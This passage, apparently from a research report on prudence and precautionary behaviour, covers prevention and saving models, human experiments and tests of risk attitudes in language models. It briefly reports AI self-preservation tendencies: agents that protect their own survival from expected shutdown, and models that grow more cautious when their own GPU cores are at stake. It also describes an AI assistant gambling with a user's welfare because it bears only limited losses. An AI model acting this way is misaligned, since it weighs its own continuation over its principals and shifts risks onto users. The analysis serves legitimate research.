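Courbage, Rey and Treich connect this to the choice of where to put a risk. A prudent agent wants to be richer in the period when it bears the risk. In the one-period model, paying for prevention makes the agent poorer in that period. In the two-period model, the agent pays for prevention in the safe period, which raises its expected wealth in the risky one.

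Under Menegatti's assumption about wealth, the CARA agent spends more than a risk-neutral one whenever pₙ is below ln((exp(x) − 1)/x)/x, where x = αL. This threshold is about 0.54 for αL = 1 and 0.77 for αL = 10. A higher α therefore widens the range of probabilities at which the agent spends more, whereas in the one-period model it narrows that range.

The result depends heavily on the wealth assumption, though. If the possible loss is $100 and the agent has only $5 less today than Menegatti assumes, the cost becomes exp(0.55) = 1.733, which is above the benefit. The agent would then spend less than a risk-neutral one, even though it pays in advance.

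In the two-period model, the important feature is that paying for prevention doesn't leave the agent poorer when the loss arrives, rather than the delay itself. Courbage, Loubergé and Peter (2017), in *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks*, note that this model has the same form as a one-period model in which prevention requires something separate from the agent's wealth, such as unpleasant effort.

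When the two are separated, background risk also makes a prudent agent spend more on prevention. Suppose an independent, zero-mean risk will affect tomorrow's wealth whether or not the loss occurs. The utility gained by avoiding the loss then rises by θ(w₂ − L) − θ(w₂), where θ is again the utility lost by adding the risk. This difference is positive for a prudent agent, and the background risk doesn't change the utility lost by paying for prevention today.

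If an agent with logarithmic utility will have 100 tomorrow and could lose 50, adding a background risk of plus or minus 30 raises the utility at stake from 0.693 to 0.869, or by about 25%. According to Peter's survey, Eeckhoudt, Huang and Tzeng (2012), among others, showed that this response to background risk can characterise prudence, much as precautionary saving does.

If the second risk is another possible loss, risk aversion is enough to make the agent spend more on preventing the first, because the first loss does more harm if the agent has also suffered the second. Courbage, Loubergé and Peter proved that this holds even when the two losses are negatively correlated, as long as they can happen together.

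### When the agent can also save

Menegatti's agent can move resources into the future only by spending on prevention. Peter (2017), in *Optimal self-protection in two periods*, also lets the agent save and finds that prudence is associated with less prevention, as in the one-period model.

With no interest and no discounting, the reason takes two lines. As in the model without prevention, the best level of saving s equates marginal utility today with expected marginal utility tomorrow:

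u'(w₁ − e − s) = p(e)u'(w₂ + s − L) + (1 − p(e))u'(w₂ + s).

The left side is also the cost of spending another dollar on prevention today. The right side is the cost in the one-period model, with w₂ + s as the agent's wealth if no loss occurs. Saving therefore makes the two models equivalent, so it no longer matters that the agent pays for prevention in advance.

In the CARA example, an agent that kept prevention at the risk-neutral level would save only about $6, half the precautionary premium for a risk of plus or minus $50. But saving makes the agent poorer today and richer tomorrow, so the cost of prevention, measured relative to marginal utility without a loss, rises from 1.649 to 1.859. The benefit on the same scale stays at 1.718, so the agent now prefers to cut prevention.

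The effect on total spending can be large. In the next worked example, the probability of losing $100 is 0.611 × exp(−0.02e), where e is the number of dollars spent on prevention. A risk-neutral agent spends $10, which lowers the probability to one half. The other agents have CARA utility with α = 0.01, and today's wealth satisfies Menegatti's assumption.

| Agent | Spending on prevention | Remaining probability of loss |
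|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $10.00 | 50.0% |
| CARA, pays out of the wealth at risk | $2.41 | 58.2% |
| CARA, pays a period earlier and can't save | $11.38 | 48.6% |
| CARA, pays a period earlier and can save | $2.41 | 58.2% |

The last agent also saves $13.45. It accepts a higher chance of the loss but has more money left if the loss happens. An observer who saw only its prevention spending might think it was careless.

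The low spending depends on the high probability. If prevention instead worked well enough that a risk-neutral agent would reduce the risk to 10%, with p(e) proportional to exp(−0.1e), the CARA agent that can save would spend $4.36 more than the risk-neutral one.

Menegatti and Rebessi (2010), in *On the substitution between saving and prevention*, analyse the two choices together. Saving leaves less money for prevention today, and it also reduces the benefit of prevention, because a richer agent loses less utility from the same loss. Hofmann and Peter, in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, found that when agents can save, those with more concave utility always buy more self-insurance (such as a backup). They buy more self-protection (such as testing) only if the probability of loss is small enough, so the two kinds of prevention still differ in a two-period model.

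*Precautionary motives with multiple instruments* shows that saving, self-protection and self-insurance partly replace one another when an agent uses several of them against the same income risk. This makes it harder to infer an agent's preferences from a single kind of precaution, since low spending on one could reflect heavy use of another.

I think Peter's result is the better default for an agent that can freely move resources between periods, because Menegatti's agent would usually want to save if it could. Menegatti's model is more relevant when the agent can't save, for example because today's budget expires at midnight.

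### When the agent doesn't know the probability

All of these agents know how likely the loss is and how much prevention would help, unlike the agents in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (Berger, 2014). Suppose an agent thinks the probability of loss is either 10% or 30%, and that both are equally likely. An ambiguity-neutral agent treats this as a 20% probability. An ambiguity-averse agent dislikes not knowing which figure is right, and acts as if 30% were the more likely one.

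Berger evaluates tomorrow by calculating the agent's expected utility U under each possible probability and combining the results as φ⁻¹(E[φ(U)]). The agent is ambiguity averse if φ is concave, just as it is risk averse if u is concave. As with risk, aversion alone doesn't determine whether the agent spends more. The agent also needs what Berger calls an ambiguity prudence attitude, which means that its absolute ambiguity aversion, −φ''/φ', doesn't rise with U.

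The effect then depends on how prevention changes the ambiguity. Testing might lower both probabilities by five percentage points, to 5% and 25%, or cut both by a quarter, to 7.5% and 22.5%. Either way, the average falls from 20% to 15%, but only the proportional cut narrows the gap between the two possibilities. It also helps most if the worse figure is right, the case an ambiguity-averse agent weighs most heavily.

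If agents spend on prevention a period in advance, an ambiguity-averse agent with this attitude spends more than an ambiguity-neutral one under the second kind of testing. Under the first kind, it spends more if its ambiguity aversion strictly falls as U rises, and the same amount if it is constant. When prevention increases the ambiguity, the condition no longer guarantees higher spending.

In the one-period model, by contrast, Snow (2011) found that ambiguity aversion reduces spending on the first kind of testing and increases it on the second. Ambiguity there affects both the cost and the benefit of prevention, because the agent pays out of the wealth at risk. Berger's agents avoid this problem partly because they can't save. If they could, today's cost would depend on tomorrow's uncertain marginal utility, and the clear result would probably disappear.

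## Can an agent act cautiously without a prudent utility function?

An agent with linear utility is neither risk-averse nor prudent. It may still conserve its reserves if running out would end its activity, because it would lose any later earnings. Borrowing limits and distrust of its own forecasts can also lead an agent to hold reserves without a prudent utility function. Measuring prudence in an AI agent therefore requires ruling out these other explanations.

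### A budget that must stay above zero

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that only maximise their expected total reward. An agent starts with a budget b and has a fixed number of rounds. Each round, it picks an action, receives a reward R and adds it to the budget. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and earns nothing more. The budget can't go below zero, so the agent never bears a loss larger than what it has left. Its effective reward, which they call the clipped reward, is

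max(−b, R).

The clipped rewards add up to the change in the budget, so the agent is really maximising its expected final budget, with ruin counted as zero. The value of holding budget b in round t is

v(b, t) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b' | b) v(b', t + 1),

where the sum covers only next-round budgets b' above zero. The second term rewards survival, because a ruined agent gets none of that future value. The first term rewards gambling, because the agent keeps the whole of any gain but bears a loss only up to b. This is limited liability, the position of shareholders who can lose no more than they invested.

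In the paper's main example, an AI assistant earns rewards that represent a user's satisfaction, and the user leaves if the total runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme (very detailed) one.

| Answer | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average clipped reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 (100%) | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
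| Extreme | 10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant picks the extreme answer because it would lose 10 in either bad outcome, and the extreme answer is half as likely to produce one. For a budget b between 20 and 100, the extreme answer's clipped average is 9.5 − 0.05b and the moderate answer's is 7, so the assistant prefers the extreme answer in the last round whenever its budget is below 50.

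### When the agent is cautious and when it gambles

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that, for any horizon, there is a budget above which the agent becomes risk-neutral and picks the action with the highest average reward. For the assistant, more than 100 per remaining round is always enough, because no run of bad luck could then ruin it. The budget needed for risk neutrality falls as the end approaches.

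An assistant with linear utility can act cautiously when its budget is small and its horizon is long. With a budget of 10, asking for more detail gives up 8 in clipped reward compared with the extreme answer, but raises the chance of survival from 95% to 100%. If the future were worth the same after either answer, asking would be better once that future was worth more than 160. But a successful extreme answer also doubles the budget to 20, so the assistant needs an even longer future before asking is better. In the computed policies, it stops choosing the extreme answer somewhere between a horizon of 100 rounds and one of 200. It then builds a reserve by asking for more detail repeatedly, gaining 1 each time, until its budget exceeds 20 and it can give a moderate answer and survive even if the user is dissatisfied.

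Their first theorem gives a general condition. Let β be the safest action's advantage in the probability of surviving this round, d the clipped reward it gives up, and V_max and V_min the highest and lowest values of the future across positive budgets. The agent picks the safest action if

β ≥ (d + V_max − V_min)/V_max.

A longer horizon raises V_max. Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that the gap between V_max and V_min need not grow as fast, so eventually a tiny gain in safety is enough to make the agent act cautiously. This seems right for the assistant, which can always recover from a low budget by asking for more detail. If every action carried some risk of ruin, the gap could grow with the horizon and the argument might fail.

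A second theorem covers survival to the end of the horizon. Every path that ends in ruin has a total reward of −b, because the agent loses exactly what it had. The agent therefore picks the action most likely to keep it alive if that action's advantage in survival probability, multiplied by b, at least offsets any lower expected return from the paths on which it survives.

Under the third theorem, the agent gambles when the extra average gain from doing so exceeds its budget b plus a term for differences in future value. Gambling here means picking the action with the highest average gain and ignoring the size of the possible losses. In the last round there is no future value, so the extra gain only has to exceed b. The assistant's average gain is 9.5 from the extreme answer and 9 from the moderate one, so the theorem guarantees gambling only for budgets up to 0.5. The assistant actually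 gambles at budgets up to 50, so the guarantee can be loose.

(At one point they write that large budgets and long horizons encourage caution. Their own result on large budgets contradicts the first half of this, and their closing discussion attributes caution to long horizons and low resources.)

A simple game shows how the horizon, the number of rounds left, can change which first choice is better. A player has $1 and chooses each round between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal chances. The game ends if the player runs out of money. With three rounds left, starting with gold gives an expected final budget of $6.88, against $6.50 for silver. With ten rounds left, starting with gold gives an expected $10, against $11 for silver.

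Jarne Ornia and colleagues tried this game on five language models. All five chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when told to think for as long as they needed, and silver when told to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before answering, chose silver. The paper presents this as an illustration rather than a statistical result, and the models are now old. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning counted the full $10 loss in the last round, so its correct answer isn't evidence that it weighed survival against limited liability.

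### When someone else bears the rest of the loss

The agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, may not have limited liability. If the extreme answer goes badly, the assistant loses its remaining 10, but the principal may bear the whole 100. Increasing the penalty for the bad outcome from −100 to −1,000 has no effect on the assistant, because it can still lose only 10.

Their first remedy is to reward outcomes that only a safer action can produce. They prove that a principal can always steer the agent away from an outcome this way if some alternative action shares no outcomes with the risky one. Asking for more detail is such an action. With a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant would ask if the bonus for leaving the user neutral were more than 8.

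That remedy sacrifices reward, because asking produces an average of only 1 before the bonus, and the principal would prefer the moderate answer, which averages 7. The moderate and extreme answers both produce satisfied users, and dissatisfaction is the only outcome unique to the moderate answer, so the principal would have to give dissatisfaction a positive reward to steer the assistant towards the moderate answer.

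The other remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead. By one estimate, the number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of the future divided by the safer action's survival advantage. But planning further ahead can make the agent too cautious. With a small budget and a very long horizon, it avoids even the moderate answer. A larger budget seems a more direct fix, and with one round left, any budget above 50 would be enough.

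The model assumes a single resource, known odds and an agent that optimises perfectly. The results are theorems about such agents, so they apply to deployed systems only to the extent that those systems plan this way.

### Borrowing limits

Running out of resources can matter even when the agent survives it. Suppose an agent with quadratic utility, which has zero prudence, earns 100 in each of three periods, with no interest or discounting. Now add a risk of plus or minus 30 to its second income. If the agent can borrow freely, it still saves nothing in the first period. If its second income turns out to be 70, it borrows 15 against its third income and consumes 85 in each of the last two periods.

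If it can't borrow, it must consume whatever it has after the bad draw. With first-period saving s, its second-period consumption is 70 + s after the bad draw and 115 + s/2 after the good one. Quadratic utility has linear marginal utility, so the agent sets first-period consumption equal to the average of these:

100 − s = 92.5 + 0.75s.

It saves 4.3, the same amount to one decimal place as the logarithmic agent saved against the same risk in the two-period model. An observer could not tell from the amount saved alone which agent was prudent.

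*Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving* (Carroll and Kimball, 2001) shows that a quadratic agent behaves this way only at levels of wealth where the limit may or may not bind. If the agent in the example started with at least 45 more, it would never hit the limit, and the risk would not affect its saving. If its third income were 200, it would hit the limit after either draw, and the risk would again have no effect.

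The borrowing limit changes the value of wealth rather than the utility function. Below a wealth of 100 in the second period, the agent consumes all of an extra unit, and above 100 it consumes half. This kink makes the marginal value of wealth convex, as a positive third derivative of the utility function would. Carroll, Holm and Kimball (2020), in a later paper also titled *Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving*, prove that both risks and borrowing limits increase the prudence of the value function by bending consumption in this way. But the two effects are not always additive. A retiree who saves enough for possible nursing-home fees may never come near a borrowing limit, so the limit no longer gives them a reason to save.

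The third derivative of the utility function can even be irrelevant to whether risk raises total saving in an economy. *On Aggregate Precautionary Saving* (Huggett and Ospina, 1998) proves that when agents face individual income shocks and a borrowing limit, total saving is higher than without the shocks for any strictly concave utility function. The increase occurs if and only if the limit binds for some agents. An AI agent with a daily quota would face a similar limit if it couldn't borrow from tomorrow's quota, and it might save some of today's if unused quota carried over.

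### Planning for the worst case

An agent may also save because it doubts its own forecast. In robust planning, the agent estimates the odds but plans for somewhat worse ones. A parameter θ sets the penalty for departing from the estimate, so a lower θ means the agent trusts its estimate less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a version that gives bad outcomes more weight by multiplying each outcome's estimated probability by exp(−V/θ), where V is the outcome's discounted value, and rescaling the results to add up to one.

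Suppose the quadratic agent has b = 1/400 and an income of 100 in each of two periods, with a risk of plus or minus 30 on the second. If it trusts the 50% probability of the bad outcome, it saves nothing. With distrust set at θ = 30, it plans as if that probability were 72%. This lowers the average income it plans for in the second period, so it saves 6.5.

Rawat simulated a similar effect for an agent with CRRA utility and a relative risk aversion of 2. The agent believed that its income, which ranged from 1 to 5 each period, averaged 3.8. Rawat then tested the agent's saving policy in a world where income averaged 2.4.

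| Planning method | Score in the expected world | Score in the worse world | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −4.941 | −8.694 | 76.0% |
| Robust, θ = 5 | −4.942 | −8.672 | 75.5% |
| Robust, θ = 2 | −4.948 | −8.486 | 71.5% |
| Knows the worse odds | −5.465 | −7.606 | 39.2% |

The robust agents consumed less and built larger reserves. When the forecast was right, they did almost as well as standard planners. When it was wrong, the θ = 2 agent closed about a fifth of the gap between standard planning and planning with the true odds. Because the agent was already prudent, the simulation shows that distrust can add to precautionary reserves but provides little evidence on whether distrust alone can create them.

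Better evidence on that point comes from a model by Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999), which the online lecture series QuantEcon sets out in *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings*. The consumer has quadratic utility, but distrust of the income forecast still raises saving. Distrust has the same effect on consumption and investment as greater patience. If β is the weight on next period's utility, k the strength of distrust and α² the variance of surprises to consumption, a distrustful consumer behaves like a trusting one if its own weight is only

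β − kα²β/(1 − β).

With β = 0.95, α² = 0.0227 and k = 0.05, this is 0.928. The consumer's lower patience then exactly cancels the extra saving, so one can't tell from consumption and investment data alone whether the consumer is patient or distrustful. In the formula, the effect of distrust also grows with the variance.

### How to separate these from prudence

A survival budget can make an agent with linear utility look prudent or imprudent in the choice that defines prudence. Suppose the agent has an even chance of 100 or 50, must attach a risk of plus or minus 60 to one of them, and will earn a further F if it isn't ruined. If it attaches the risk to the 100, it always survives. If it attaches the risk to the 50, it has a one-quarter chance of ruin, in which case it would lose F but be spared 10 of the 60 loss. It therefore chooses the 100 and looks prudent if F is above 10, but chooses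 the 50 and looks imprudent if F is below 10. With a risk of plus or minus 30, ruin is impossible and the agent is indifferent, as its linear utility implies.

An observer should therefore vary the spread of a risk that averages zero and can never cause termination. The worst outcome must also leave the agent enough wealth that it cannot later be ruined or reach a borrowing limit. For the three-period quadratic agent, this requires at least 45 of extra starting wealth when the risk is plus or minus 30, and at least 90 when it is plus or minus 60.

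| Agent, with ruin and borrowing limits out of reach | Extra saving, ±30 | Extra saving, ±60 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with a survival budget | None | None |
| Quadratic, with a borrowing limit | None | None |
| Quadratic, with distrust (θ = 30) | 6.5 | 19.9 |
| Logarithmic (prudent) | 4.3 | 15.6 |

The agent's beliefs matter as well as the actual rules. If an AI agent expects its operator to shut it down when its balance gets low, it may be protecting its survival even in an experiment where a low balance can't lead to shutdown.

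This test doesn't separate prudence from distrust, since both make the agent save more as the spread grows. The observer would also need to vary how much reason the agent has to trust the odds, for example by letting it inspect the random-number generator. If the agent then stops saving extra, distrust is the more likely explanation.

Some agents might apply the same distortion whatever the evidence, because their designers built it into the planning method. Rawat cites a proof by Petersen and colleagues (2000) that this kind of robust planning is equivalent to planning with exponential utility. A linear agent with θ = 100 would pay $43.38 to remove a plus-or-minus $100 risk, the same amount as the CARA agent with α = 0.01. Putting the quadratic agent's utility inside the exponential gives a function with a positive third derivative. A quadratic agent that plans this way would therefore make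 prudent choices between gambles with known odds, even though the utility function its designer wrote down has zero prudence.

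## Do people who test as prudent behave as the theory predicts?

People who test as prudent tend to save more, and some of them take fewer preventive measures. Most of the effects are small, though, and some depend on how researchers measure prudence. Researchers have compared measured prudence with saving and prevention only in people, but the results also matter for language models, which learn from text that people wrote.

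### Prudence and savings in the Netherlands

In *Higher Order Risk Attitudes, Demographics, and Financial Decisions* (2011; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2014), Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen gave 17 choices between lotteries to 3,457 members of an internet panel representing the Dutch population and to 109 students. Five of the choices tested for prudence. In one, participants faced an even chance of €90 or €60 and chose which of the two amounts to add a risk of plus or minus €20 to. A participant's prudence score was the number of prudent choices out of five.

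Panel members averaged 3.42 prudent choices and students averaged 4.45. Someone choosing at random would average 2.5. Some panel members had a one-in-ten chance of receiving real money from one of their choices, while others only imagined the payoffs. The chance of real money made almost no difference to the average (3.39 with it, 3.43 without).

The number of prudent choices people made in the experiment predicted their saving outside it. About 81% of panel members had a savings account, and each additional prudent choice was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher probability of having one, a difference of about 8 points between people who made five prudent choices and people who made none. Each prudent choice was also associated with about 20% more wealth, or 12% after controls for income, education, home ownership and other characteristics. The 12% estimate is significant only at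 the 10% level. In the full sample, risk aversion predicted neither savings accounts nor credit card debt.

This supports the theory only indirectly. The theory predicts how much a person's saving rises when their future becomes riskier, but Noussair and colleagues compared how much different people had saved. More educated people were more prudent and wealthier, which could explain part of the association. Prudent people might also choose secure jobs and then have less reason to save, which would weaken the association.

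If prudence leads people to save against risk, it should matter more for people with uncertain incomes. Noussair and colleagues looked separately at participants whose finances had changed over the past year. In this group, each additional prudent choice was associated with about 25% more wealth, compared with 20% in the whole sample. The difference is in the predicted direction but smaller than the standard error of either estimate.

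### An experiment that varied the risk

*Higher order risk preferences and economic decisions* (Xu, Boksem and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction more directly. The study measured each participant's prudence in two ways, and the two measures were strongly correlated. Participants then made saving and investment decisions under different levels of background risk. More prudent participants did more precautionary saving.

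This is better evidence than the Dutch survey because the experimenters controlled the risk, so the participants' choice of jobs couldn't affect it. The result could also arise because people who understand such tasks better both make more prudent choices and respond more to risk. Noussair and colleagues did find that students with higher scores on a short reasoning test made more prudent choices.

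Xu and colleagues also measured temperance, a preference for keeping two unavoidable risks apart, which corresponds to a negative fourth derivative of utility. In theory, temperate people invest less in risky assets when their background risk rises. Noussair, van de Kuilen and colleagues (2022) reported in an earlier summary of the experiment that the average participant did this. But a participant's own temperance didn't predict how they invested, and Xu and colleagues found the representative participant neutral towards temperance, so something else probably caused the average response. In the Dutch panel, by contrast, each temperate choice lowered the probability of owning risky investments by 1.1 percentage points.

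### How prudent are people?

Economists usually express the strength of prudence as relative prudence, which is absolute prudence multiplied by wealth. For CRRA utility, it equals γ + 1. Noussair and colleagues used the lottery choices to estimate a representative person's relative prudence at between 1.68 and 2.24, depending on the stakes and the assumed utility function.

*Prudential Saving* (Bostian and Heinzel, 2011) used saving decisions instead and got an average of 3.90. It gave 20 undergraduates at the University of Virginia up to 60 scenarios, each with an income now, an income some days later and interest averaging 20% on anything saved. Either the later income or the interest rate was uncertain. Two randomly chosen scenarios determined each student's payment. The students immediately received whatever they hadn't saved, and returned 2 to 14 days later for the rest.

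Bostian and Heinzel's average estimate of 3.90 is fragile. They obtained estimates for only 17 students, ranging from 0 to 87 with a median of 3.35, and excluded outliers from the average. Their model also assumes that people are prudent, so the estimates couldn't have shown that the students weren't. The students saved more than half of their first income on average, but 20% interest over at most two weeks gives almost anyone, prudent or not, a reason to save.

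The estimates also depend on how much the students are assumed to have consumed outside the laboratory. The model fitted badly until Bostian and Heinzel added this assumed amount, which was between $108 and $810 depending on the delay. They acknowledge that a different amount could produce very different risk attitudes from the same decisions. Their model also separates dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption, so its estimate of 3.90 isn't directly comparable with the lottery estimates.

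Estimates from household data vary even more. Bostian and Heinzel report that Karen Dynan (1993) found a relative prudence of only 0.14 to 0.16 in American consumption data. That is too low for any risk-averse CRRA agent, whose relative prudence is γ + 1 and therefore above 1. When Lee and Sawada (2007) allowed for borrowing limits in Dynan's model, the estimate rose to between 0.84 and 1.09.

CRRA may be the wrong utility function for many people. Noussair and colleagues offered two further choices, and an agent with logarithmic utility would be indifferent in both. A CRRA agent with γ above 1 would take the safer option in one and the prudent option in the other, while one with γ below 1 would take neither. Among the students, 37% took the safer option and 83% took the prudent one. At least 46% therefore took the prudent option but not the safer one, a pair of choices that no CRRA agent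 would strictly prefer, although some of these could be mistakes. Anyone who measured only these students' risk aversion and assumed CRRA utility would have underestimated their prudence.

### Prevention among German pupils

The evidence on prevention is weaker. Schneider and Sutter studied 658 pupils at four German schools, nearly all aged between 10 and 18. Each pupil made 18 choices between a sure amount and an even-chance lottery. From these choices, Schneider and Sutter derived six certainty equivalents for each pupil, fitted a smooth utility curve to them and calculated the curve's derivatives. By this measure, 67% of the pupils were prudent.

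The pupils also answered questions about their behaviour, such as whether they packed food for long journeys to avoid getting hungry (short-term prevention) and whether they worked for good grades to keep their career options open (long-term prevention). The table shows the change in each behaviour, in standard deviations, associated with a one standard deviation increase in prudence, with standard errors in brackets.

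| Behaviour | Count of prudent choices | Simple score from three certainty equivalents | Score from the fitted utility curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 0.011 (0.023) | 0.086 (0.036) | 0.058 (0.034) |
| Short-term prevention | −0.027 (0.033) | −0.067 (0.038) | −0.119 (0.033) |
| Long-term prevention | −0.008 (0.038) | −0.020 (0.034) | 0.010 (0.042) |
| Cautious planning | −0.044 (0.042) | 0.100 (0.031) | 0.028 (0.051) |
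| Smartphone addiction | −0.071 (0.032) | −0.132 (0.030) | −0.160 (0.025) |

Pupils who were more prudent by the fitted-curve measure did less short-term prevention, as Eeckhoudt and Gollier's one-period model predicts when the probability of a loss is about one half. Prudence had no clear relationship with long-term prevention, although Menegatti's two-period model predicts that more prudent people do more of it. Neither result is a strict test of the models, because their predictions depend on how likely the loss is, and nobody knows how likely these pupils were to go hungry on a train.

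The measures also give different results. The count predicted neither saving nor prevention. It comes from three choices about where to place a risk, the same kind of choice that Noussair and colleagues used. Schneider and Sutter consider the count too coarse, and note that in an earlier study of Chinese children and adolescents, the answers to one of these three choices were indistinguishable from random ones.

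The precautionary premium depends on absolute prudence, but Schneider and Sutter measured u'''/u', which equals absolute prudence multiplied by absolute risk aversion. A pupil can therefore get a high score by being very risk-averse. This may be one reason why prudence and risk aversion had a correlation of 0.56 among the pupils, compared with 0.26 in the Dutch panel and about zero among the Dutch students. Schneider and Sutter chose this measure to compare risk-averse and risk-loving pupils, and they controlled for risk aversion in the fitted-curve results.

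### Vaccination, screening and laboratory tests

Mayrhofer and Schmitz (2020), in *Prudence and Prevention*, matched the Dutch panel's prudence scores with health surveys of the same people. They treated flu vaccination as self-protection because it makes illness less likely. Among people aged 60 or over, 74% had been vaccinated in the past year, and the probability was 1.4 percentage points lower for each additional prudent choice. People who made four or five prudent choices were 7.5 percentage points less likely to have been vaccinated than those who made none or one.

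There was no such difference among people aged 41 to 59 as a whole. Among those in this group with a chronic illness or poor health, the difference was 22.6 points, but this estimate comes from 153 people and has a standard error of 12 points. All of these differences are significant only at the 10% level. The firmest result, significant at the 5% level, is for people aged 60 or over. They averaged 2.5 flu vaccinations over six years, and each additional prudent choice was associated with 0.12 fewer. The published article, *Prudence and prevention* (Mayrhofer and Schmitz, 2025), also reports the negative relationship only for older or chronically ill people.

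The theory may not explain this. The one-period result assumes that people pay for prevention out of the wealth at risk, but the Netherlands offers the vaccine free to people over 60 and to those with certain chronic illnesses, the groups in which the effect appears. If the only drawback for them is time or inconvenience, the situation is closer to Menegatti's model, in which prudence tends to raise prevention. If they worry about side effects, the possible harm is to their health, which the vaccine is meant to protect, so the one-period argument could apply.

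Mayrhofer and Schmitz treated screening as self-insurance, because early detection makes an illness less harmful. They examined four kinds of screening in three age samples. Only one of the 12 estimates for prudence differed from zero at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce. This is unsurprising, because the theory doesn't predict a clear effect of prudence on self-insurance. But it does predict that more risk-averse people will buy more self-insurance, and they didn't get screened more often. This may be because choices about money are a poor guide to choices about health.

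Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems. Mayrhofer and Schmitz summarise one by Krieger and Mayrhofer (2017), in which prudent subjects chose significantly less prevention than other subjects, while risk aversion had no significant effect. In another experiment, Masuda and Lee (2019) varied when the loss could occur and found that prudent subjects made less effort than a risk-neutral person would, even when the loss would come later. This contradicts Menegatti's prediction for agents that can't save, though it would fit Peter's model if the subjects saw the payments as money they could save or spend outside the laboratory.

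### From people to AI agents

In studies of people, answers to questions about gambles only weakly reveal the preferences that govern saving and prevention. The regressions by Noussair and colleagues explain less than 10% of the variation in wealth, even with controls such as age, income and education.

The connection could be even weaker in a language model. A model trained on human text might answer questions about gambles as a prudent person would, yet not conserve its budget when it acts as an agent. Its training data could also include these tests and the answers that count as prudent. The Dutch participants answered in much the same way with real and imaginary money, but they had experience of earning and spending real money, so their results may not justify testing a model with imaginary payoffs.

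The human estimates can't be used directly in a model of an AI agent either, because converting relative prudence to absolute prudence requires knowing the agent's wealth. A relative prudence of 2 means an absolute prudence of 0.02 per dollar at a wealth of $100, but 0.002 at $1,000. The precautionary premium for a plus-or-minus $10 risk would be about $1 in the first case and 10 cents in the second. Bostian and Heinzel could at least estimate a student's monthly spending. For an AI agent, the relevant wealth might be its budget for the task, its operator's bank balance or something else.

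Xu and colleagues' design would be easier to transfer to AI agents. An experimenter could measure an agent's prudence with choices between gambles, then change only the spread of a future risk and record how much more the agent holds back. This wouldn't require assumptions about the agent's total wealth, and it would show whether the agent's answers predict its actions.

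## Can prudence be measured in language models?

Researchers have measured risk aversion in dozens of language models, usually by having them choose between a gamble and a sure amount. Searches in early December 2026 found no study that had offered a language model the choice that defines prudence, which is where to attach an unavoidable risk. Studies of risk aversion can't substitute for a direct test of prudence, but they show what one would need to control for.

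### Choices between a gamble and a sure amount

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models in a wide range of situations and compared them with older ones. In the basic task, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an invented currency) and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. They repeated each choice 50 times and estimated the certainty equivalent from the point where the model switched from the gamble to the sure amount. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent at 10 tokens. Because the sure amounts were whole numbers, an agent that prefers the gamble to 9 tokens but takes 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral here.

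OpenAI's full-size GPT models moved towards risk neutrality, from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions changed less steadily. The smallest fell from 8.97 tokens to 7.06 by GPT-5.4, but by GPT-5.6 all sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more likely to calculate the gamble's average payoff and act on it. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when they were shown all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. They usually calculated the average correctly too, but more often chose against it because of details in the scenario. Among GPT replies that chose the higher average, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% in the older model to 93% in the newer one. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's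 written reasoning may not reflect how it decides.

Their "stability" scores are standard deviations and differences between certainty equivalents, so a higher score means a less stable model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models compared. Its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens across repeats of the same prompt, compared with at most 0.04 for the others, and shifted by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately. One passage wrongly describes it as "substantially more stable" than its competitors, as if higher scores meant greater stability.

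Mikaelson and colleagues also ran the task in dollars. The gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, with equal probability, and the average ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows roughly what share of the average each model would give up to avoid the gamble.

| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
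| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

A CRRA agent with no other wealth would give up the same share at every stake (13% for the logarithmic agent). A CARA agent that gave up 5% at $10 would give up 48% at $1,000. The Claude and Gemini models fall between the two, much closer to CRRA, so a test at one stake would poorly predict their behavior at another.

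Five of the nine models also changed their choices depending on who would receive the tokens, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for themselves or another AI system. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person.

When attaching a consequence to the tokens changed how cautious models were, it usually made them more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their final tokens would determine how many extra GPU cores (processors used to run AI) the recipient got, how strongly its future responses would be steered towards helpfulness, or how much money a person received. Of the 42 comparisons with usable data, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards caution. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 became more cautious when their own GPU cores were at stake, while GPT-5.6 didn't respond to any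 consequence. It is unclear whether the models treated any of these consequences as real.

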